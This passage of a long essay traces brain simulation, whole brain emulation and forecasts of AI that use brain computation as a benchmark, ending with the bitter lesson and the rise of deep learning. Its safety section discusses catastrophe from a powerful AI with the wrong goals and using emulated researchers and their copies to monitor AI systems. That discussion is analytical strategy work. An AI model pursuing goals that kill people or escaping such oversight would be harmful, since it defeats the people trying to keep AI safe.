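Critics judged the project by the goal that had made it famous, simulating a whole human brain, which it never achieved. Yves Frégnac, a French cognitive scientist who belonged to the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, said that ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, blamed the original question. He said the project had no list of reasonable problems to solve because its goal was basically "to understand the brain."

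Pipa and colleagues, the five experts who wrote the ten-year assessment for the Commission, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They credited the project with major contributions to digital neuroscience, meaning brain research that relies on shared data, atlases and simulation. They counted more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and considered the human brain atlas one of the most complete. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it.

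The assessors mostly judged the infrastructure project that emerged after 2015, while the critics judged the promise that had won the grant, so their verdicts conflict less than they seem to. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, also defended gathering data without a single grand hypothesis, particularly when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. But a count of users can't show that an atlas has explained anything. Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that the human brain is "still not fully understood", and that work to connect its smallest parts with behaviour is at an early stage. These admissions matter more than the performance targets to the question of whether brain research would produce the design for AI.

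### Why running tissue need not be intelligent

A larger computer alone would not have made Blue Brain's simulated cortex think. One reason is that a network's abilities depend on its individual connection strengths, which averages do not preserve. Suppose an artificial unit has two inputs, with weights of 1 and −1. Its output is positive whenever the first input is larger, so it can be used to tell which of two lights is brighter. Swapping the weights leaves their average and spread unchanged, but the unit now gives the wrong answer every time. The connection strengths in the rat model came from averages with random variation, so the model did not contain what a real rat had learned.

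Random synapse strengths would matter less if the model could learn, as artificial networks do from their random starting weights. In the 2015 model, repeated signals briefly strengthened or weakened synapses, but there was no lasting plasticity. The model also had no eyes or body, and no environment that its activity could affect. Its only outside input was pulses that the researchers sent down its input fibres. Markram said in 2009 that his team had not trained its simulated column of cortex. Adding lasting plasticity would require knowing how real synapses change over hours and years, and then giving the simulated tissue something like an animal's experience.

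The researchers also had no test of whether the tissue did anything useful. They compared rates, delays and patterns of firing with those in real cortex. These are sensible checks for a model of tissue, but a model could pass them all and still be unable to recognise anything. The closest they came to testing ability was an experiment in which Markram and colleagues stimulated two places in the model and checked whether single neurons responded differently. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart. But the researchers compared the responses themselves, and nothing in the model used the difference to make a decision. Even a randomly wired network can respond differently to different inputs.

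Researchers had no agreed test for brain simulations, so it was hard to determine what anyone had simulated. In 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat brain, and the work won a major supercomputing prize. Markram wrote to IBM accusing Modha of "mass deception", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Supercomputing prizes reward the size and speed of a calculation, neither of which shows that a model can do what a cat does.

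The Human Brain Project later came closer to testing function by connecting models to robots. In one demonstration described by Pipa and colleagues, researchers trained a model to manipulate objects with a simulated robot hand by letting it practise the task, which is also how AI developers train their networks.

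## The case for copying a brain before building AI

Blue Brain's makers filled in most of the connections in their simulated rat cortex from averages, so it held no individual rat's memories. Advocates of whole brain emulation proposed instead to copy the connections of one individual brain, and with them whatever that individual had learned. Because this would require no theory of intelligence, they thought it might succeed before anyone could design human-level AI. Some also argued that developing emulation first would be safer. That is a separate claim, since emulation could come first and make matters worse, or be the safer route but arrive too late.

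### Porting software that nobody understands

The economist Robin Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing intelligence from scratch was one of the hardest design tasks people would ever face. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compared copying a brain to porting a program, which means moving it to a new machine or language. Programmers can port a program without understanding how it works if they know its language well. The equivalent knowledge for a brain is how each small unit, such as a cell or synapse, changes state when its neighbours signal to it.

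The forecast depended on AI being hard to program. Hanson expected computers to match the brain's processing power well before programmers could write software to match its abilities, so emulation could arrive in between. He acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed with him about the difficulty.

Hanson still favoured the argument two decades later. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of the same name, he described asking people with at least 20 years in AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time. An answer of 10%, for example, would mean that the whole distance takes 200 years at a constant rate, which leaves plenty of time for emulation. But this kind of estimate assumes that progress will continue at its past rate, so it could not account for a faster method.

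### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed what copying a brain would require. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage as a research goal because engineers could list the missing capabilities and extrapolate from existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. That made emulation easier to plan, but it did not show that AI would take longer.

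*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the images into a model, and simulating it. Researchers would begin with small samples to find out how much detail a copy needs. Once an automated pipeline could turn a piece of tissue into a working model of that particular piece, the remaining work would mostly be scaling up, from a worm with 302 neurons to an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. Researchers could also use the animals to test the emulations. If they trained a snail before scanning it, the emulated snail should still show the trained response.

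The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. At the coarse end, modellers must understand what whole brain regions compute. At the fine end the physics is familiar, but the amount of computing becomes enormous. In an informal poll, most workshop participants settled on levels 4 to 6:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain in real time | Year when $1 million buys enough computing |
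|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every neuron's connections and firing | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents inside each cell | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |

The earlier year in each row applies if computing gets cheaper at the rate seen in supercomputers, and the later year applies if it follows the slower trend for ordinary machines. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. Even on the slower trend, a project with $1 billion to spend could afford the computing in 2049 instead of 2068.

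All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, meaning that events at a small scale affect the larger system only through a few summary quantities. A computer has scale separation, so an emulator can copy the bits and ignore the exact current in each wire. Turbulent water lacks it, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. They accepted that emulation may be infeasible if the brain also lacks scale separation. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that a copy would have to reproduce the brain at the level of molecules. The roadmap's estimate for tracking single molecules is 10^43 FLOP/s, which is 10^21 times the requirement at level 5.

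Sandberg and Bostrom also qualified the claim that copying needs no theory. Researchers need some understanding of what brain tissue does to know which data matter and whether a model works, though emulation still needs much less theory than Kurzweil's route. They warned that money would speed up this theoretical work less than scanning or computing, since microscopes are easier to buy than insight.

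### A probability distribution for the arrival date

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced single dates with a range. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each of which worked as follows:

1. Draw a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology (roughly level 5), and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Extrapolate the price of computing to find the year when that budget buys enough.
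2. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, and add the time it takes to succeed, typically about a decade.
3. From the same starting year, draw a much more uncertain time for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a running model.
4. Take the latest of the three dates, because emulation needs all of them:

arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

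In half of the scenarios where emulation arrived at all, it arrived before 2064. The middle half of arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% were before 2040. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg said readers should take these predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they largely combined his own guesses. He had assumed that the neuroscience problem has a solution, and he had no comparable project to help him estimate how long it would take. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticised an earlier version, which had a median of 2059, for assuming that the cost of computing would soon stop falling. When Sandberg switched to different computing data, the median moved by only five years, but the share of scenarios in which computers never became good enough fell from 51% to 20%.

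The model also includes no date for AI, so it cannot show whether emulation or AI would come first. To argue that emulation would, an advocate still had to rely on a judgement like Hanson's that AI was harder.

### Why the order might matter for safety

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, then on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the safety case in a 2011 talk at the AGI-11 conference. MIRI (2014) later released the recording. The idea already had support among people who worried about AI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon cites an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer entry to general AI. The poll covered only a small, self-selected group.

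Their argument began with values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said that the goals a powerful AI might have vary far more than those of animals, and that most large changes such an AI could make to the world would kill people. Giving a designed AI the right goals therefore leaves little room for error. An accurate copy of a person would already care about roughly what that person cares about, without anyone having to write those values down.

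Emulations would also be more familiar. Psychologists and economists already know a good deal about how people respond to incentives, so governments could choose whom to copy and design institutions for the copies before the technology was ready. No one could prepare this way for an AI whose mind had yet to be designed.

Emulations might then help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Salamon imagined an arms race in which the leading side reaches emulation four years ahead of its rival, the same lead she said the United States had with the nuclear bomb. If the leader has enough computing to run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than a human, they would have four thousand years of thinking time in those four years, which they could spend on safety. Because computers would improve slowly relative to the researchers' thinking,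 they would have more time to think for each unit of computing, and so could design AI from a deeper theory instead of relying on brute force. They could also use many copies of themselves to watch over the AI systems they built.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) saw another advantage in early emulation because slower computers would make its effects on society more gradual. Advocates cannot count both this benefit and Salamon's in full, because a gradual change requires computing to be scarce when emulation arrives and a thousandfold speed-up requires it to be abundant.

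Whether people would see brain emulation coming depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is computing, emulated mice and monkeys should give years of warning. If it is neuroscience, Sandberg thought the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress, and cheap computers might then run many copies at once. A participant in the discussion at *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, because the tools improve gradually but nobody gets any of the technology until the lock opens.

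### What owners and markets could do to copies

The features that make emulations useful for safety work also make them easy to exploit. Hanson used the example of an emulated contract lawyer to work through the economics. Suppose she would agree to be copied as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. An investor lends the money for the copy's hardware, and the copy starts work at once, since it needs no childhood or training. More copies follow as long as the wage stays above her minimum. Even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, a few like her would be enough to push the wage down to the lowest that any of them will accept, and copies of one person could end up doing much of the world's contract law.

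This competition also favors copies of capable people who will work for little and value life even when it is hard, so the typical emulation may soon have unusual values for a human, even if every scan was accurate. Hanson expected total wealth to rise and thought most people could gain if they owned shares in the new economy. He advised governments to tax emulations if necessary but not to ban or delay them, because delay would give the supporting technology longer to mature and make the transition more abrupt. In a critique of *The Age of Em*, Econlib (2016) accepted the premise of the technology but found Hanson's reasoning about the resulting society not very rigorous.

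Coercion is a more direct danger. Hanson wrote that a thief who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working. Someone could also try drugs or torture on an emulation, restore it to its earlier state and try again until its values changed. Salamon mentioned that a government could similarly use saved copies to keep resetting people to the goals it prefers. Her safety proposals used the same technique for a different purpose. They included testing the same emulation repeatedly and confining it to a carefully controlled role, though she allowed that moral objections might rule this out. The danger therefore depends largely on who controls the computers. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that openly shared emulation technology would be safer if those computers could be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if they could not.

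Emulations might also change themselves. Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examined pressures that would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could override human values, though their unity might help to solve problems of global cooperation. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the human population. Copying a human brain would not guarantee these traits, since many humans lack them.

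### Bostrom's two transitions

Even if emulation arrived safely, the problem of AI would remain unsolved. Salamon called emulation "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can do it faster. Bostrom made this central to his comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). Building AI directly involves one dangerous transition, while starting with emulation involves two, first to emulations and later to AI.

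Let p1 be the probability of catastrophe when emulations arrive, p2 the probability of catastrophe when AI follows, given that the world survived the emulations, and p3 the probability of catastrophe if AI arrives directly. The world meets the later AI risk only if it gets through the emulation transition, which has probability 1 − p1. Emulation first is therefore safer only if

p1 + (1 − p1)p2 < p3

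Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk from emulation is p1 = 0.05, the risk from AI built after emulation is p2 = 0.20, and the risk from AI built directly is p3 = 0.30. The total risk with emulation first is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24, which is lower than 0.30. If p1 is 0.15 instead, the total becomes 0.32 and building AI directly is safer. If emulations do nothing to make the later AI safer, p2 equals p3, and any risk from emulation makes emulation first the riskier order. The safety case therefore requires emulations to reduce the danger from later AI as well as to be friendlier than AI themselves.

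Bostrom saw reasons to expect that developing brain emulations first would make the later arrival of AI safer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online guide to a chapter of his book, he thought AI would cause a less explosive change in a world that already had many fast emulations, and that they might control it more easily because the gap in ability would be smaller. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead and develop AI without close rivals. But a slower transition to emulation could leave several competing powers instead of one, which he considered a danger. He also doubted that emulations would keep human values as reliably as advocates hoped, because a copy might be accurate enough to do a job before it was accurate enough to preserve a person's character. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its effect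 on the total risk was unclear.

The guide lists the conditions under which he thought promoting emulation more attractive:

- People are unlikely to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence by themselves.
- The dangers from neuromorphic AI (which emulation research might produce by accident), from a second transition and from a world of competing powers are relatively small.
- Emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.
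- It is better for superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

Progress in AI could weaken the condition about timing more than any of the others. Extra funding for emulation can change which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Salamon was already less certain that anyone could make emulation come first than she was about the rest of her case.

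## The brain as a measure of computing power

Sandberg's 2014 model gave dates for emulation but not for AI. AI forecasters often based their dates on the brain too, but without trying to find out how it works. They estimated how much computing a brain does and when machines could do as much.

Using the brain as a benchmark for computing power requires much less neuroscience than using it as a blueprint. Copying the brain's design means discovering it first, whereas the benchmark assumes only that a similar amount of computing will be enough for human-level AI, whatever the design. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes a test in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change any part of the chip, yet those methods did not reveal how it organised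 its processing. Someone could still count the chip's operations without understanding its processing well enough to copy it.

Kurzweil used the brain as both a benchmark for hardware and a blueprint for software. He used Watts's model of hearing for both purposes, and scaled up the computation it required to estimate 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

### Counting the brain's operations

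The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He judged that a computer could do its work of detecting edges and motion with about 10^9 calculations per second, and then scaled up:

brain's computing = retina's computing × (size of brain ÷ size of retina)

Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives brain-to-retina ratios from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore implies between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. Moravec's own figure for the brain was 10^14 according to Carlsmith, and 10^13 according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

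The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave these higher figures little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

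Most other forecasters counted signals at synapses:

brain's computing = number of synapses × signals per second at each × operations per signal

Carlsmith collected a dozen or so estimates of this kind. They differ mainly in the numbers of synapses and the firing rates that people assumed:

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
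| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 (bits) | about 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

These totals all rely on the same method, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. If counting one operation per signal misses most of what a synapse does, they are all too low. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per signal for a simulation detailed enough to preserve a personality, and his total rose to 10^19.

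Carlsmith also allowed for the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10^11 neurons, this again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He guessed that learning would fit within the same range, and that other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, would add little because they are slower, less precise or less common.

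To check the range, Carlsmith compared part of the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second a person can recognise. In his middle case, he multiplied this by 100 because the network falls short of human vision. He also assumed the equivalent task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10^12 by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He called the inputs "very made-up", so the result is only weak evidence that his range is not far too low.

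A looser check uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit on the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work through operations that resemble FLOP.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary below 10%. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need less. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's mechanisms as well as its performance, which is why the 2008 roadmap gave much higher figures for most levels of detail.

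The condition about software matters. By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody had human-level AI. Moravec's forecast had already failed because the software was missing. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second. Blue Brain's first machine ran at more than twice that rate before 2010.

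### Cotra's anchors for training

Training can supply the missing software, but it takes far more computing than running the trained system. One of Carlsmith's examples is ResNet-152, an image network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore asked how much computing it would take to train a powerful AI system.

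TAI stands for transformative AI. In its guide to the forecast, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines a transformative model as one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from human-level AI, since a system might have that effect without matching people at everything.

Cotra asked how much computing had gone into "training" the human brain. Because the question has no single answer, she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

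| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
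| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

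The three neural-network anchors carried most of the weight. Cotra calculated them as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computing a model does in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra's central estimate for F was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for model designs in 2020 being cruder than the brain's. P is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K and α come from a scaling law and determine how much more data a larger model needs.

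H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change has made a learner better or worse. A model learning to answer customers' calls has a short horizon because it gets feedback almost at once on whether a sentence makes sense. The horizon would be much longer for abilities whose value shows only over years. A horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much computation, and Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty.

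She then estimated when someone could afford each amount. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

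### Passing a lifetime's worth of computing

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with present systems. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure a brain growing to adulthood performs

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about a tenth of this. By 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's guide. For later models, Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, or 20 and 500 lifetimes.

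If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, these runs show that a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough for current methods to produce human-level AI. They don't show that the brain learns 500 times more efficiently than Grok 4, because that figure depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used only five lifetimes' worth. At 10^13 FLOP/s, GPT-3 had already used ten. The figure also leaves out how much data the learner received and the role of evolution, which gave newborns a brain that is ready to learn.

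Cotra did not expect the raw figure to be enough, because human inventions often work less efficiently than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, would produce transformative AI. Epoch AI reports a starting estimate of 10^27 for this anchor, which she raised to a median of 10^28. Training Grok 4 used about a twentieth of that adjusted median, not counting improvements in algorithms.

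### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that no estimate of this kind could predict when AI would arrive. In imagined conversations with Moravec and with Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith and Cotra worked, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would expect human-level AI in the year engineers managed to supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computing power seriously only because they know less about this difference.

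One difference he mentioned is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to spread its work over a huge number of neurons. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another, so it may need far fewer operations for some of the same tasks.

In his view, when AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could extrapolate only the available computing. He also thought that estimates of the computing needed would probably be too high if they were based on the best method known today, because researchers keep finding methods that need less.

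Cotra's model included improvements in algorithms, but Yudkowsky did not think a steady rate of improvement could represent the discovery of a different method. He calculated that her rate implied 2006 techniques could match any 2021 result with about 50 times the computing power. He found that absurd because researchers in 2006 still struggled to train networks with a dozen layers.

A better reply treats the forecast as an upper bound on when transformative AI arrives. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is only a "soft upper bound". This makes the forecast easier to defend but weaker, because a median of about 2050 would then be closer to a latest plausible date than to a best guess. The bound could also fail if brute force needs more computing power than the anchors allow. In *Biological Anchors* (2022),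 the blogger Scott Alexander saw reasons for error in both directions, since human designers might do better than blind evolution, but many biological processes are still beyond human technology.

Scaling laws weaken the comparison with 20 watts, because they make computing power at least a sensible quantity to track. But they do not show how much of it human-level ability requires. Cotra used the brain to estimate that amount, and evidence about scaling does not answer Yudkowsky's objection to this step.

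### How the forecast had fared by 2026

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander reviewed her original forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that most of its assumptions had held up but that its date was about twenty years too late. He attributed the error mainly to how quickly algorithms improved.

Cotra had based that rate largely on one study, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this to roughly 30% a year because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The measured rate for the most advanced systems was about 200% a year. Alexander attributes the slower AlexNet rate to the task having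 become easy, with little left to improve.

He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model against Epoch AI's data. Davidson's update added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective computing, meaning computing multiplied by gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

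If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 3^5 × 5 × 10^26, or 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 12 times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, but AI has so far caused no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. So the lifetime anchor looks too low, as she suspected when she gave it a weight of only 5%. The training run is still about 800 times smaller than her median for the short-horizon anchor.

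Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant, since developers were still scaling up much the same kind of network in early 2026. But the calculation was off in the direction Yudkowsky had predicted, and largely for the reason he gave. Researchers learned to do more with the same computing power faster than the calculation allowed for.

### Whether the benchmark did better than the blueprint

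Cotra predicted how AI would be developed clearly better than Kurzweil or Hawkins did. She assumed that developers would train larger versions of the networks they already had, and they did. However, she took that assumption from machine learning and used the brain only to estimate how much computing power they would need. Nobody can check that estimate until someone builds transformative AI. Alexander writes that the anchors fit the progress AI has made and the progress it still seems to need, but he formed that impression after the fact.

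The width of her range also made the forecast hard to prove wrong. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^13. At the growth rate Cotra expected, crossing that gap would take about 23 years, and even at the measured rate it would take almost 13. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This suggests that the date depended more on growth in computing and algorithms than on the choice of biological quantity.

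Crox's revised date of 2030 deserves some credit because he used measured growth rates instead of choosing values to fit a conclusion. The date matches what many forecasters now expect, but that doesn't test the model, since the forecasters may also be wrong.

Moravec used a benchmark too, and his predicted date of 2010 passed without human-level AI. Cotra's main improvement on his method was to include the computation needed for training. She got this from how developers build neural networks, not from any new measurement of the brain.

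## Why learning from data at scale overtook brain research

Cotra could assume in 2020 that developers would keep training larger networks because larger networks had kept performing better. A year earlier, the computer scientist Rich Sutton had published the best-known explanation for that improvement. Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly wasted effort by building human insight into their programs. His argument explains much of the lead trained networks gained over brain research. Their developers also benefited from quick experiments, early customers, an enormous supply of human writing and chips designed for video games.

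### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seven decades of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" beat all others in the end, and by a wide margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. With a fixed amount of computing power, almost the only way to improve a program is to add knowledge about its task. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on added knowledge. Sutton named two methods that can use almost any amount of computing power: learning, and search through large numbers of possibilities.

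He gave four cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Very deep search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge that would reduce the need for search | Search on a large scale, guided by judgements the program learned by playing itself |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, and later deep learning |
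| Vision | Hand-designed features such as edges and simple solid shapes | Deep networks that build in little beyond convolution |

Many chess researchers dismissed Kasparov's defeat as brute force and objected that people do not play chess that way. In all four fields, Sutton saw built-in knowledge help at first and satisfy the researchers, but progress then levelled off until someone scaled up search or learning. Researchers could in principle combine the two approaches, but work on one takes time from the other, and added knowledge tends to make a program too complicated to scale.

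He therefore advised against giving machines our own picture of how minds work, writing that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run." He considered the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects and other agents, endlessly complex because the world is. He argued that programmers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

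The four prominent successes Sutton lists do not establish a law, and he did not count the cases in which built-in knowledge lasted. One of those cases, convolution, is in his own list. Convolution applies the same detector across a whole picture, which builds in people's knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in it.

### Whether the lesson covers designs taken from the brain

Sutton warned against programming in knowledge of a task and against relying on researchers' ideas about their own thinking. His essay does not discuss neuroscience, and a scientist who records from the visual cortex is doing neither of these things. According to the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, many AI researchers nevertheless applied the lesson more widely. By about 2020, he writes, they accepted that simple methods with massive computing and data did better than hand-crafted details,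 including those inspired by the brain.

There is a good case for this wider version. A circuit copied from the brain is a fixed part of the design, like a rule of thumb about chess. It takes time to discover and program, and it may make the system harder to scale up. The delay is especially harmful for brain research, because computing keeps getting cheaper while researchers spend years working out how a circuit functions. Kurzweil's plan had all of these weaknesses, since it called for models of several hundred brain regions.

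Hawkins's plan is harder to fault on these grounds because he was looking for a single general learning method, which Sutton recommended building in. If neuroscientists had found a cortical algorithm that kept improving with more computing, AI developers could have adopted it without ignoring the bitter lesson. The lesson gives reason to doubt the value of copying the brain's details, but not the value of knowing how the brain learns. Hawkins's plan lost its leading role because a different general learning method worked first.

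### Searching for an algorithm instead of designing one

That method was gradient descent on large networks. A network's weights determine which algorithm it runs, so training is a search through an enormous number of possible algorithms for one with a low "loss", a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The builder has to specify the loss but doesn't need a theory of how to do the task.

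For a language model, the loss measures how well the model predicts text. Software first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

The loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69 when the probability the model gives the right token rises from 0.25 to 0.5. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia will predict the next word after "The capital of Australia is" better than one that has learned only grammar, so gradient descent tends to find weights that capture both. This doesn't require anyone to work out how a brain stores facts, or how the network will.

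It was not obvious that such a search would succeed, because gradient descent only takes steps that lower the loss and could have stopped at a poor set of weights from which every small change made the loss worse. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli (2026) explains why this rarely happens. The search gets stuck only at a point where the loss rises in every direction, and a network has as many directions as it has weights. Suppose, as a simplification, that each direction has an independent 50% chance of raising the loss. With 20 weights, the chance that all of them raise it is about one in a million. A large network has billions of weights, so at a point with a high loss, there is almost always a direction that lowers it.

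Ganguli thinks this may be a key reason networks can fit their training examples at all. It does not explain why they also do well on new examples. The people who build these networks usually cannot say how the finished algorithm works.

### AlexNet and the transformer

The first demonstration to change many researchers' minds came in computer vision. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters, trained on more than a million photographs that were each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. For more than four in five new photographs, its five best guesses included the right label, a considerably better result than any earlier system's. Its rivals relied on features that experts had designed by hand.

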